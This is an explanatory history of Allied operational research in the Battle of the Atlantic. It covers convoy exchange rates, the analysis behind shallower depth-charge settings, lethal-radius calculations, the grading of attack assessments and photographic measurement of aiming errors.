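# Anti-submarine operational research in the Battle of the Atlantic

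## U-boats, convoys and the scientists attached to the commands

Operational research is the quantitative study of ongoing operations to advise their commanders. During the Second World War, British and American commands took on small groups of scientists for this work. The best known of these groups studied the Battle of the Atlantic, the campaign of 1939 to 1945 in which German submarines, the U-boats, tried to cut the sea routes to Britain. The scientists designed few weapons and mostly studied how crews used the aircraft, explosives and radar sets they already had. They proposed changes such as setting depth charges to explode at shallower depths, painting aircraft lighter colours, sailing larger convoys and getting more flying hours from the same number of aircraft. Their work bears on the wider question of whether changing how people use equipment can gain more than new equipment.

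Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), who took part in the work, drew together the statistics of ASWORG, the US Navy's own group of analysts, in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*. In the chapter *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, they confidently describe a new depth setting for airborne charges as a "minor change" with which aircraft eventually became the equal of ships as killers of U-boats. That is a lot to credit to one adjustment, since the same years also brought a stronger explosive, better radar and far more aircraft. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the new setting from the effects of these other changes.

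### A surface ship that could dive

A U-boat of this period was essentially a surface vessel that could submerge for a limited time. Diesel engines drove it on the surface and charged its batteries. Because diesels need air, a submerged boat ran on electric motors until the batteries ran out. According to Walton, an independent scholar who reviewed the British air campaign in 2015, the common 500-ton type could travel 14,000 miles on the surface at 6 knots, or 2,800 miles at 17. Submerged, it could travel 14 miles on one battery charge at 8 knots, 28 miles at 6, or 65 miles at 4, so a charge lasted less than two hours at the highest of those speeds and about sixteen at the lowest.

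Merchant convoys usually crossed the Atlantic at 7 or 9 knots, so a submerged U-boat could keep up with a slow convoy for two or three hours and with a fast one hardly at all. It had to surface to find ships, follow them or get ahead of them, and aircraft could see it there. Lancaster University quotes Patrick Blackett, the physicist who set up the British research section, as calling this the "fundamental scientific background to the whole campaign".

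An aircraft could succeed against a U-boat by sinking it or, just by appearing, by making it dive, which slowed it so much that it lost the convoy. Making a U-boat dive saved ships but left no wreck to count, which later made it harder to work out what the aircraft were achieving.

### Convoys, packs and weapons

A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together with warships as escorts. The British had learned its value in the previous war. *Submarines in World War I* reports that by October 1917, 99 convoys had brought 1,501 ships into port and lost ten. Escorts searched for submerged U-boats with Asdic, now called sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. Asdic worked well enough that in 1940 the U-boats began attacking on the surface at night.

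In 1941 U-boats began to hunt in wolf packs. As many as 25 spread out about 20 miles apart across a convoy route. The first to sight the convoy reported it by radio and followed, headquarters called in the others, and each then attacked as its commander saw fit. According to Walton, a large pack took 20 hours or more to assemble, during which the U-boats were mostly on the surface and exchanged a good deal of radio traffic that the Allies could intercept. Sternhell and Thorndike's chapter *Start of Wolf Packs* analyses 17 attacked convoys. On average, 4.2 U-boats engaged each convoy and torpedoed 4.6 ships, while the escorts and aircraft sank 0.65 U-boats.

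The main weapon against a U-boat was the depth charge, a canister of explosive that water pressure set off at a preset depth. An explosion within a certain distance of the boat, called the lethal radius, was almost certain to sink it. Aircraft dropped their charges in a "stick", a line along the direction of flight. Many aircraft also carried ASV radar, which used reflected radio pulses to detect ships and surfaced submarines in darkness or beyond visual range. From June 1942 some also carried the Leigh Light, a searchlight for night attacks. The Germans soon had receivers that warned them of the radar.

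### The campaign in tons per U-boat

Analysts on both sides of the Atlantic followed the campaign with one number, the tonnage of merchant shipping sunk for each U-boat lost. (Gross tons measure a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) The number is the product of two others:

tons sunk per U-boat lost = tons sunk per U-boat per month at sea × months at sea before loss

Sternhell and Thorndike give both factors for the Atlantic in three consecutive chapters: *Start of Wolf Packs*, *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States* and *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*.

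| Atlantic only | Average number of U-boats at sea | Tons sunk per U-boat per month at sea | Months at sea before loss | Tons sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 1941 | 30 | 5,500 | 9 | 50,000 |
| January–September 1942 | 57 | 8,000 | 13 | 100,000 |
| October 1942–June 1943 | 104 | 3,200 | 8½ | 28,000 |

The German fleet grew from about 54 ocean-going U-boats in April 1941 to about 200 in December, but the average U-boat sank only about a quarter as much shipping per month as in the previous nine months. The British had begun to escort convoys all the way across the Atlantic and to route them around known packs. Evasion also kept U-boats away from the escorts, and their average life at sea more than doubled. Aircraft sank almost no U-boats. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, boasted that an aircraft could no more sink a submarine than a crow could kill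 a mole. The historian Colin Baxter credits Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that protected shipping and attacked U-boats, with only one sinking before 1942.

After the United States entered the war, Dönitz sent his boats to the American coast in January 1942. Ships there sailed alone, often at night and silhouetted against the lights of coastal cities, and the navy had too few escorts and aircraft to protect them. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts over 80 merchant ships sunk by U-boats off the East Coast by the end of April. The exchange rate doubled to its worst level of the war because the U-boats had found easier targets. Allied weapons had not got worse; the lethality of Coastal Command's attacks, meaning the share that sank the U-boat attacked, had risen from about 2.5 to about 4 per cent.

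Coastal convoys began in the middle of May. The U-boats moved to the Gulf of Mexico, where an average of four of them sank 41 ships that month, and convoys followed them there. Over the whole American zone, the average U-boat sank 2.7 ships a month in the first half of the year and 1.4 in the following three months. Sternhell and Thorndike attribute this fall mainly to convoying. More equipment, as well as better organisation, may have contributed, because between April and July the number of anti-submarine ships available in the zone rose from 68 to 134, and aircraft from 350 to 580.

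The U-boats returned to the mid-Atlantic gap, which land-based aircraft could not reach. In March 1943 they sank 627,000 tons of shipping worldwide, or about 45,000 tons for each U-boat lost, using Walton's count of 14 losses that month. In early May about 40 U-boats attacked convoy ONS 5, which had some 30 ships and about eight escorts, and sank 12 ships in a day. Fog settled that night, and the escorts foiled about two dozen attacks without loss. The U-boats broke off after losing at least five boats in the battle. Worldwide in May, the Allies sank 44 U-boats and lost 265,000 tons of shipping, or 6,000 tons for each U-boat sunk. Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

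Between March and May, the Allies gained new equipment, including very-long-range aircraft, small escort carriers and a radar that German receivers could not pick up. Their escort groups were also better trained, and ships and aircraft worked together more closely. Walton notes that codebreakers were reading most German radio traffic except in 1942 and during a few short spells in 1943. The exchange rate does not show how much each of these contributed. The table does show that, over the full nine months, the amount U-boats sank fell by three-fifths, while their survival time fell by only about a third.

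The measures of success conflict in the last phase of the battle. In 1944 U-boats began to use the Schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesels while submerged. Aircraft radar detected a Schnorkel at about a third of the distance at which it detected a surfaced boat, if it detected one at all, and the share of air attacks that sank a U-boat fell from 25 to 18 per cent. By that measure, aircraft were becoming less effective. But submerged boats were slow, and according to *Schnorchel U-Boats Operate in British Home Waters* the average one sank less than a tenth of a ship per month at sea that autumn. Worldwide totals for June 1944 to April 1945 work out at about 2,300 tons of shipping sunk per U-boat lost.

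### The section at Coastal Command

Coastal Command acquired scientists because of new equipment. Its signals staff were unfamiliar with ASV radar, and in the autumn of 1940 an officer from the radar laboratories came to show squadrons how to use it. Blackett, who had already built a research group for the anti-aircraft guns, became scientific adviser to the commander-in-chief in March 1941. By the middle of that year the Command wanted to know how the radar sets performed on real patrols. The Operational Research Section (ORS) started work under Blackett in June, with advice from Harold Larnder, who headed a similar section at Fighter Command. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) is the official account.

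Blackett left for the Admiralty in January 1942. E. J. Williams, another physicist, succeeded him, followed by Larnder at the end of that year and then by C. H. Waddington, a biologist who later wrote the section's history. The section averaged about 16 members and never had more than about 25. Lancaster University lists physicists, communications experts, mathematicians, physiologists and biologists among them. From mid-1943 they worked in four groups. The first covered operations against U-boats, and the second covered attacks on enemy shipping, photographic reconnaissance and weapons. The third covered planned flying and maintenance, and the fourth covered weather and navigation. A separate statistical section did the routine counting. Little of the work involved advanced mathematics. INFORMS's *The Origins of OR* describes much of wartime operational research as gathering data and doing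 basic statistics on it.

The section's main advantage was its access to operational records. Blackett explained why this mattered in a 1941 memorandum that the Air Ministry reprints. The evidence on how weapons performed was in the operations room, in signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records, and secrecy kept it from the laboratories that designed the weapons. Someone with scientific training therefore had to work where the records were. He proposed taking, for example, six months of air attacks on U-boats, working out what they had achieved, comparing that with the known performance of the weapons, and only then considering a change of tactics. He thought the first step was valuable by itself because operational staffs quite often did not know what they were achieving.

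He also warned against reading too much into small numbers. Suppose a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, and in service A scores two successes and B four. Is the department wrong? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *x* successes when the average is *m*:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{-m}m^{x}}{x!}$$

If the department is right and crews used both weapons equally often, each success has a 60 per cent chance of coming from weapon A. A would then get two or fewer of the six successes about 18 per cent of the time, so a record that seems to overturn the calculation could arise by chance even if the calculation were correct.

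The scientists advised the officers, who made the decisions. The head of the section ranked below the heads of the air staff's branches, though he could go directly to the commander-in-chief. In a 1943 paper on report writing, Larnder compared the section to a court jester, free to say things inside the Command that nobody else could. Reports for outsiders normally needed a covering letter from the air staff. The staff sometimes forgot to consult the scientists. At a meeting with no scientist present, they decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry judges that this was almost certainly a mistake, since the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type until the end of the war.

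Such verdicts call for some care, because the Air Ministry's historians worked mainly from accounts that the research sections wrote about themselves. Their most striking figure is the success rate of attacks on U-boats still in view, which rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent by 1944. The ORS claimed a share of the credit. Sternhell and Thorndike's figure for aircraft never passes 25 per cent in any period. The two need not conflict, because the American figure covers all air attacks, including those on U-boats that had already dived, but the choice of which attacks to count greatly affects how impressive the results look.

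### What there was to measure

U-boat sinkings, the obvious measure of a new tactic, were too rare to show quickly whether it worked. In the last nine months of 1941 aircraft made about 18 attacks a month on U-boats, and about 2.5 per cent succeeded. At that rate, six months would bring 108 attacks and fewer than three sinkings. Doubling the lethality of attacks would have raised the expected number of sinkings to 5.4, but by Blackett's formula there was still about a one-in-five chance of seeing three or fewer. Six months was also a long time to wait. Sternhell and Thorndike's one overall conclusion is that measures and countermeasures followed each other so steadily that no other conclusion held for long.

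Tonnage per U-boat lost rested on plenty of data, but it doubled when Dönitz moved his boats to a new coast, regardless of what Coastal Command was doing. A useful measure had to accumulate data faster than sinkings did and remain stable when the U-boats moved. It also needed a known connection to ships saved, so that keeping a U-boat under water counted.

Analysts could use combat reports to count how many U-boats were still in sight when the depth charges fell, and photographs to measure how far crews missed by. Sighting records showed which side had seen the other first. Convoy statistics covered thousands of voyages, whereas planned maintenance was tested in one squadron. A mathematical theory of search predicted how many sightings a given amount of flying should produce, so a shortfall pointed to a fault or a German countermeasure. The Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool tested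 escort tactics in wargames. U-boats had to cross the Bay of Biscay to get to and from the French ports, and the record of the campaign there is long enough to show how soon each gain wore off.

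## Attack reports and the depth at which charges exploded

When E. J. Williams joined the ORS in 1941, he immediately began studying why Coastal Command's aircraft sank so few U-boats. He used reports of past attacks and the official assessment of each attack's results. Hendrie, a wartime airman of the Command, writes in the thesis *Coastal Command 1939-1945* that Captain Peyton-Ward, the naval liaison officer at headquarters, also interviewed crews who had attacked submarines.

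Only about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk the U-boat, 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and another 15 per cent had done some damage. Baxter counts 215 attacks up to May 1941, while the Air Ministry says the analysis ran to August, but their percentages agree. On Baxter's total, two boats were sunk, about five were probably sunk and about 32 were damaged. In the other 175 or so attacks, the boat apparently escaped undamaged.

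Two sinkings in 215 attacks were too few to give a precise success rate, since they would be consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 3.4 per cent. Williams therefore examined where the U-boat was when the charges fell. In about 40 per cent of attacks, it was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. That would be 86 of the 215 cases, enough to estimate the share to within about 7 percentage points.

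The timing is the weak point because it came from crews in the middle of an attack. *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, a later order transcribed by the forum member k9kiwi, required crews to time the interval exactly, preferably with a stopwatch, while one man counted over the intercom. The earlier times were probably rougher.

Williams estimated that a boat in view or only just submerged was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. If the 40 per cent of attacks made on boats in the first group are worth ten units each and the other 60 per cent are worth one, the first group accounts for 400 of every 460 units, or 87 per cent of the possible sinkings. The Command had nevertheless set its depth charges for boats that had been out of sight for longer.

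A December 1939 paper had already pointed out that many U-boats were at or near the surface when attacked, and that attacks on long-submerged boats would achieve little. The air staff also knew that surfaced boats were the most important targets, but nobody had worked out what this meant for the depth setting.

### Why the charges went off at 100 feet

Until then, crews had usually dropped charges with either a one-second delay fuse or a hydrostatic pistol, a firing device worked by water pressure, set to 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners chose these depths by working out how deep a U-boat could get if it started to dive when it saw the aircraft and kept diving until the charge exploded.

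In effect, this meant aiming at one typical dive. The trouble is that a charge has to be in the right place and at the right depth, and the chance of sinking the boat is roughly the product of the two:

$$P(\text{sunk}) \approx P(\text{right place}) \times P(\text{right depth})$$

A charge set to explode at 100 feet had a reasonable chance of being at the right depth only if the U-boat had been diving for some time, and by then the aircrew no longer knew where it was.

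The later instruction to crews assumes that a crash-diving U-boat moves at about 6 knots, or 10 feet per second. A charge dropped from 50 feet and set to a depth of 25 feet explodes about five seconds after release, after two seconds in the air and three in the water. If part of the hull is visible at release, the boat therefore travels 50 feet before the explosion. If the boat disappeared 15 seconds before release, it travels 200 feet from the point where it vanished, and if it disappeared 30 seconds before, it travels 350 feet.

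Suppose the boat turns and ends up 20 degrees off the line the pilot expected. The sideways error is 17 feet for the boat that was visible at release, 68 feet for the one that vanished 15 seconds earlier and 120 feet for the one that vanished 30 seconds earlier. The charges have a lethal radius of 15 to 20 feet, so only the visible boat is still in serious danger. It has also had the least time to turn.

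American analysts later worked out the general rule for attacks by ships. According to *Attacks by Surface Craft*, a chapter of a wartime study, the area in which a submarine may lie grows roughly as the square of the time since the attacker last located it, even if the submarine holds its course. The extra area it can reach by turning or changing speed grows roughly as the cube of that time. Ships could use sonar until shortly before the attack, whereas a pilot had only a patch of disturbed water to go by.

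A deep setting also lengthened the delay. A charge that sinks 25 feet in three seconds averages about 8 feet per second. At that rate it would need about 12 seconds to reach 100 feet, and the boat would cover another 90 feet in the extra time. Even a perfectly placed charge would be lethal only to a boat between 80 and 120 feet down, using the larger radius of 20 feet, and the attacking crew could not see how deep the boat had gone.

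### The boat on the surface

Against a surfaced boat, the crew knew the position well but the charge exploded too far below it. Take a boat whose keel is 15 feet under water. A charge that explodes at 100 feet is 85 feet below the keel, more than four times the lethal radius even with perfect aim. The table repeats the calculation for other depths. The last two columns show how far to one side of the keel the charge can be and still have the keel within its lethal radius, *r*. With *d* as the vertical distance between charge and keel, that sideways margin is

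$$x=\sqrt{r^{2}-d^{2}}$$

| Depth of explosion | Distance below keel | Sideways margin, 15-foot radius | Sideways margin, 20-foot radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 85 feet | none | none |
| 65 feet | 50 feet | none | none |
| 50 feet | 35 feet | none | none |
| 32 feet | 17 feet | none | 11 feet |
| 25 feet | 10 feet | 11 feet | 17 feet |
| 19 feet | 4 feet | 14 feet | 20 feet |

The calculation treats the keel as a line and ignores the width of the hull, so the margins are approximate, but they show that halving the depth from 100 feet to 50 could help only against a boat that had started to dive, not one that was fully surfaced. With a 20-foot radius, a charge exploding at 50 feet reaches up to a depth of 30 feet, so the boat in this example would have to sink another 15 feet before its keel came within range.

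Nobody knew the lethal radius precisely. Hendrie found published values for the 250-pound charge ranging from 9 to 33 feet, and took about 19 feet as the average from operational records. Even with a radius of 33 feet, a charge exploding at a depth of 100 feet could not sink a surfaced boat, and one exploding at 50 feet would fall just short. The case against the old setting therefore held across the published values, but the advantage of 25 feet over 50 depended more on the radius being small.

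A much bigger explosion at 100 feet could also have reached a surfaced boat. Lancaster University reports that the ORS thought the effect of an explosion fell off roughly with the square of distance, whereas the Admiralty assumed a slower, linear decline. On the ORS's rule, extending a 20-foot radius to 85 feet would take about 18 times the explosive power. No aircraft could carry a useful number of charges that powerful, so it was far more practical to make charges explode closer to the boat.

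### Why a better explosive still mattered

The shallower setting did not make the size of the explosion irrelevant. The region in which a charge is lethal is a sphere, and its volume grows as the cube of its radius:

$$V=\frac{4}{3}\pi r^{3},\qquad \frac{V_{2}}{V_{1}}=\left(\frac{r_{2}}{r_{1}}\right)^{3}$$

Increasing the radius by 20 per cent increases the sphere's volume by 73 per cent (1.2³ = 1.73). The Air Ministry rounds this to 75 and treats it as the gain in lethality, which is reasonable when the boat could be anywhere in a region much larger than the sphere. The gain may be smaller for a surfaced boat, because its depth is already known. At the 25-foot setting, increasing the radius from 15 feet to 18 widens the sideways margin by about a third, from 11 feet to 15.

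Either way, the gain was worth having, and the ORS pressed the Command to get the strongest explosive available. The existing charges were filled with Amatol, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and TNT. The proposed replacement was Torpex, which combined TNT with aluminium powder and the scarce explosive RDX. Baxter estimates that Torpex was about 50 per cent more powerful under water, while Hendrie considers a figure of 30 per cent more likely. If the effect of an explosion falls off with the square of distance, the lethal radius grows as the square root of the power. A 50 per cent gain in power would then increase the lethal radius by 22 per cent and the lethal volume by 84 per cent, while a 30 per cent gain would increase them by 14 and 48 per cent. The Admiralty allocated explosives for the war at sea, and in 1941 it gave priority to torpedoes and the ships' forward-firing Hedgehog projectiles.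 Aircraft depth charges filled with Torpex did not arrive until the end of April 1942.

### From 100 feet to 25

Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet, or just below the surface, but the Command could not adopt it immediately because, according to the Air Ministry, no pistol available at the time of his analysis could set off the charge at less than 100 feet. A pistol that worked at 25 feet had to respond to a quarter of the water pressure at 100 feet.

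Accounts of the change in depth setting differ. Baxter writes that the Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted Williams's report at its first meeting, in the summer of 1941, and that the setting changed from 100 feet to 50 as a first step. Lancaster University dates the reduction to 50 feet to the end of 1941. The Air Ministry omits the 50-foot stage and moves directly to the 25-foot pistol that appeared in July 1942. Most likely, the committee agreed on 50 feet in the summer and squadrons were using it by the end of the year. The Air Ministry's remark about 100 feet would then describe the setting before the change.

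The ORS was not satisfied with 50 feet. According to Lancaster University, fuse errors could make a charge set to that depth explode at about 65 feet, which the table above shows is hopeless against a surfaced boat.

The date when the 25-foot setting came into use is more certain. Hendrie reports that Peyton-Ward discussed a new pistol, the Type 13, with a firing depth of 26 to 30 feet, at a meeting on 29 November 1941. In late February 1942, Captain George Creasy, the Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare, regretted that the Command had not had the 25-foot setting and a better explosive over the previous six months. He thought that with them it would have sunk many of the "seriously damaged" U-boats. Hendrie says the problems with the fuse lasted until June 1942. The setting came into general use that summer, about a year after Williams had asked for it.

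Even then, charges may have exploded deeper than the nominal 25 feet. Hendrie also mentions a pistol that fired at 32 feet, and in the simple geometry above, a charge with a 15-foot radius misses a surfaced boat at that depth. In August 1944 a committee was aiming for 16 to 24 feet, but the average depth did not come down to 19 feet until January 1945.

Blackett later gave a much simpler account, recalling that captured U-boat crews thought the British had introduced a far more powerful explosive, when "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster". Baxter points out that the prisoners were right, because the British had also introduced Torpex. The adjuster also had no 25-foot setting in 1941. Analysis of existing records identified the problem, but fixing it took a new firing device and months of work on fuses. The device was small, though, and let the Command keep its aircraft and basic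 weapon.

### How much lethality rose

Two figures circulate for the gain. According to HistoryNet, American attacks "instantly" became five times as lethal when the depth setting was changed from 75 feet to 25. The other figure, a tenfold gain, was a forecast by Williams, who expected shallower charges and closer spacing within the stick to raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

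The British figures rise more slowly, and they do not all count the same attacks.

| Period | Depth setting | Attacks that sank the U-boat | Attacks counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 1941 | 100–150 feet | 1% definitely, 2.5% probably | All | Air Ministry |
| 1941 | 100 feet, then 50 | 2–3% | U-boat in view | Air Ministry |
| Mid-1942 | 25 feet coming in | 6% | Not specified | Baxter |
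| July–December 1942 | 25 feet | 7% | Apparently all | Lancaster University |
| July–October 1943 | 25 feet | 30% | U-boat in view | Baxter |
| 1944 | 25 feet | About 40% | U-boat in view | Air Ministry |
| End of the war | About 19 feet | Over 45% | U-boat in view | Baxter |

Walton gives a still higher figure, up to 60 per cent, for the few surfaced boats that crews attacked in the last months.

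By the end of 1942, after about half a year with the new setting, lethality was 7 per cent. This was seven times the 1 per cent of definite sinkings in Williams's data, but only twice the figure for definite and probable sinkings combined. Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who led Coastal Command from June 1941 to February 1943, had hoped confidently for at least 20 per cent and was bitterly disappointed. In August 1942 he cited an attack by one of his aircraft on a British submarine, HMS *Talisman*, saying that she had been on the surface and had sailed on undisturbed. The Admiralty replied that *Talisman* had been at 47 feet and that the damage needed at least 14 days of repairs.

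Could the first rise have been luck? Coastal Command sank 15 U-boats between July and December 1942, which at 7 per cent implies about 214 attacks, almost exactly as many as in Baxter's earlier total. If the seven definite and probable sinkings in that earlier group were all real, chance alone would give the later group 15 or more of the 22 about one time in 15. That is suggestive but not conclusive. On Baxter's count of a single sinking before 1942, however, luck is a very poor explanation, and the real improvement was larger than the assessments of 1941 would suggest. (How far such assessments could be trusted became a subject of study in its own right.)

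The record does not show how much of the improvement in 1942 came from the new depth setting. Torpex reached the squadrons at the end of April, and the shallow pistol became reliable in June or July, so for some weeks some crews had the new explosive without the new setting. That period was too short for a useful comparison, because at the rate of attack implied for later that year, two months would bring only about 70 attacks and, at 6 per cent, about four sinkings. The first Torpex charges also went to the squadrons with the best attack records, so a higher success rate among their users might have had nothing to do with the explosive. Joubert guessed that the change of setting had been at least as effective as Torpex, since most attacks caught the boat only just below the surface.

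The larger rise, from 7 per cent to 30, came the following year. The standard charge, its filling and its nominal setting were the same in both periods, so none of them can have caused the rise directly. Part of it comes from how attacks were counted. If the 7 per cent covers all attacks, and Williams's proportions still held, it corresponds to about 15 per cent for boats in view or just submerged and 1.5 per cent for the rest. On a like-for-like basis, lethality perhaps doubled, from about 15 per cent to 30.

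By then crews were practising more and aiming better. In April 1943 the U-boats also began staying on the surface to fight aircraft with their guns. They shot down many Coastal Command aircraft, but the crews that got through knew their target's position and depth. The shallow setting was right for such a target, so it probably contributed more to the successes of 1943 than it could have in 1942, when more boats dived.

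The crews had also become more selective. The instruction that k9kiwi transcribed, which dates from after the U-boats had begun to fight back, defines a "Class A" target as one that is on the surface or has been submerged for less than 15 seconds. This made Williams's dividing line part of the crews' orders. They were usually not to drop depth charges on a boat that had been down for more than 30 seconds. Instead, they were to fly at least 30 miles away, stay there for half an hour and come back under cover of cloud or sun in the hope of finding it on the surface again.

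That advice was sensible, but it also affects the statistics. In 100 attacks at the rates just estimated for late 1942, the 40 on boats in view or just submerged would sink six, and the other 60 would sink about one. If crews stopped making those 60 attacks, lethality would rise from 7 per cent to 15, although they would sink about one boat fewer. The benefit would come later, if crews still had the saved charges aboard when the boat resurfaced.

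## Photographs, claims and post-war records of sinkings

Every lethality figure depends on someone's judgement that a particular U-boat sank. This was hard to tell, because a boat disappeared whether it sank or dived. Oil and wreckage helped, but a damaged boat could leak oil and still get home, and some crews may have ejected debris to mislead their attackers. Escorts often had to rejoin their convoy before more convincing evidence floated up.

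In Britain, a committee of the Admiralty's Anti-U-boat Division assessed each attack and graded it by letter. According to McCartney (2020), in *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel*, its members were staff-trained officers who worked through the attacks in batches. One of them could see the signals of the Operational Intelligence Centre, which tracked U-boats from decrypted messages and other sources. McCartney (2013), in *The Maritime Archaeology of a Modern Conflict*, takes the grading standards from Admiralty files.

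| Grade | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Known sunk | Conclusive evidence |
| B | Probably sunk | The committee believed the boat had sunk but lacked the evidence for an A |
| C | Probably damaged | A promising attack, possibly a sinking, with too little supporting evidence |
| D | Probably damaged | Enough damage to send the boat back to base |
| E | Probably slightly damaged | |
| F | Insufficient evidence of damage | |
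| G | No damage | A U-boat was present |
| H | Insufficient evidence that a U-boat was present | |
| I | Target not a submarine | |

American assessors added a grade, J, for attacks with too little evidence to assess. Their analysts counted A and B as sinkings and usually left H, I and J out of the statistics. *Attacks by Surface Craft* acknowledges that a submarine was probably present in a considerable number of the H attacks. Leaving those attacks out overstates lethality, since nearly all of them must have failed.

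Assessors could easily award an A when the evidence resembled the U-boat Archive's *U 524 Photos*, but few attacks ended so clearly. The sequence shows depth charges splashing and detonating, the bow rising as the boat sinks stern first, and survivors clinging to a large floating cylinder.

### Bad aim or weak charges

At the end of 1942 Coastal Command was still sinking disappointingly few U-boats, even with the shallower depth setting. Crews claimed to miss by only about 20 yards along the aircraft's line of flight and 10 yards to either side of it, which the air staff thought reasonable. According to Lancaster University, the damage done to U-boats implied errors of about 60 yards along the line of flight and 25 yards to either side. Either the crews aimed worse than they believed or the charges were weaker than everyone thought.

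A method in *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter of an American wartime study, shows how far apart those two sets of figures are. The chapter considers a depth charge with a lethal radius of 17½ feet, used against a 500-ton U-boat that is in view or has only just dived. To sink the boat, the charge must explode within about 20 feet of its centre line and no more than 95 feet ahead of or behind its middle. Each charge therefore has a lethal area 40 feet wide and 190 feet long. If an aircraft crosses the boat at right angles and drops four charges 40 feet apart, the stick covers 160 feet along the aircraft's track and 190 feet across it. The chance of a sinking is then

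$$P(\text{sunk}) = P(\text{range error} < 80\text{ ft}) \times P(\text{line error} < 95\text{ ft})$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the boat, and the crews' figures are taken as the average errors, about 70 per cent of such attacks should have succeeded, a higher rate than anyone achieved. Average errors of 60 and 25 yards give an expected success rate of 19 per cent.

The two explanations called for different weapons. The air staff wanted a heavier bomb with a larger lethal radius, while the ORS wanted more, smaller bombs, which would put more explosions into the same length of stick. (Lancaster University says the Admiralty favoured the heavy bomb, while the Air Ministry names Coastal Command's own air staff. Both may have favoured it.) The ORS even suggested going down to 100 pounds. This was unlikely to be popular, because Coastal Command had started the war with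 a 100-pound bomb, and Baxter recounts that a direct hit with one, scored by mistake on the submarine HMS *Snapper*, broke four light bulbs in her control room.

The disagreement was about how fast the lethal radius grows with the weight of the charge. Under the ORS's inverse-square rule the radius is proportional to the square root of the weight, and under the Admiralty's linear rule it is proportional to the weight itself. The table applies both rules to 600 pounds of weapons dropped on a surfaced boat with its keel at 15 feet, assuming a lethal radius of 19 feet for the 250-pound charge. The depth settings of 25 feet for the depth charge and 35 feet for the 600-pound bomb come from the instruction that k9kiwi transcribed, and the 25-foot setting for the 100-pound weapon is an assumption. Each figure is the sum of the sideways margins within which the explosions would be lethal.

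| 600 pounds carried as | ORS's rule | Admiralty's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One 600-pound bomb | 22 feet | 41 feet |
| 250-pound charges (2.4 on average) | 39 feet | 39 feet |
| Six 100-pound charges | 40 feet | none |

The ORS was right, by its own rule, to oppose the 600-pound bomb, but its 100-pound alternative would have been hardly better than the existing charge against a surfaced boat. By the Admiralty's rule, the 600-pound bomb was only slightly better and the 100-pound bomb was useless.

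The American figures support the ORS. *Attacks by Aircraft* gives lethal radii of 17½ feet for 250 pounds of TNT and 25 feet for 450 pounds. The second figure is closer to the 23½ feet that the square-root rule predicts from the smaller charge than to the 31½ feet that the linear rule predicts. The chapter concludes that, weight for weight, the US Navy's 350-pound bomb was markedly better than its 650-pound one, and that a British bomb of 265 pounds was slightly better still. Attacks with more charges also succeeded more often. Between July 1942 and July 1943 American aircraft sank or damaged the U-boat in 13 per cent of attacks with one to three charges, 21 per cent with four and 34 per cent with five or more, though the aircraft that carried more may have had other advantages.

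The 600-pound bomb's one advantage was that crews could drop it from as high as 5,000 feet, while the limit for the depth charge was 500 feet. The extra height may have appealed to crews once U-boats began shooting back.

### Measuring the misses

The ORS could determine aim from photographs without knowing whether the boat had sunk. Hand-held cameras gave it almost no measurements, so aircraft began to carry a fixed camera, a standard F.24 with an eight-inch lens. It was mounted vertically, with a mirror that turned its view towards the horizon. Crews had orders to switch it on at least five seconds before releasing the charges.

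In the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of attacks, but only about a quarter of attacks yielded pictures that the ORS could measure with reasonable accuracy. Nearly two-thirds of the photographs still came from hand-held cameras. The ORS could use only a quarter of those, compared with more than half of the mirror-camera pictures. On these proportions, giving every photographing crew a mirror camera would have raised the measurable share of attacks to at least a third. Most failures occurred because the U-boat or the horizon was out of the frame, usually owing to the camera's narrow view, or because somebody had switched the camera on too late. The cure for late switching was to connect the camera to the bomb release.

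To turn a slanting photograph into a plan, an analyst projected it through a lens of the same focal length as the camera's and tilted the image until the horizon was level. This gave the right shape but not the scale. For a camera at height *h*, a point on the sea at an angle *θ* below the horizon is at a distance

$$D=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The photograph gives the angle *θ* but not the aircraft's height *h*. If the aircraft was at 100 feet and the crew reported 80, every calculated distance would be 20 per cent too short. A scheme to record the radio altimeter reading with each picture never came into operation, so the analysts took the scale from something in the picture, such as part of the U-boat, the height of the explosion plumes or the spacing of the charges. They preferred to use several of these together. Later they laid a ready-made perspective grid over the print. The grid assumed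 that the camera pointed 10 degrees below the horizontal, which was not always true, but this mattered less than the uncertainty in the scale.

The measurable attacks were a biased sample. When a crew flew along the length of the boat and close to its centre line, the plumes tended to hide the boat, and the photograph usually could not be measured. The sample therefore lacked many of the attacks with the smallest line errors, and *Attacks by Aircraft* notes that this made the measured line errors for attacks along the boat somewhat too large. This bias does not affect the range errors, on which crews and scientists disagreed most.

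### Aim and spacing

The early photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards in range and about half that in line. The ORS had been roughly right, and the crews' errors were two and a half to three times as large as they had claimed.

When the analysts plotted all the measured sticks on one diagram, the centres clustered around a point some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Instructions and training had both stressed aiming ahead to allow for the U-boat's movement. But a boat at 6 knots moves only about 17 yards in the five seconds between release and explosion, so crews were allowing far too much. Because they tended to err in the same direction, the error was much easier to correct than random scatter would have been.

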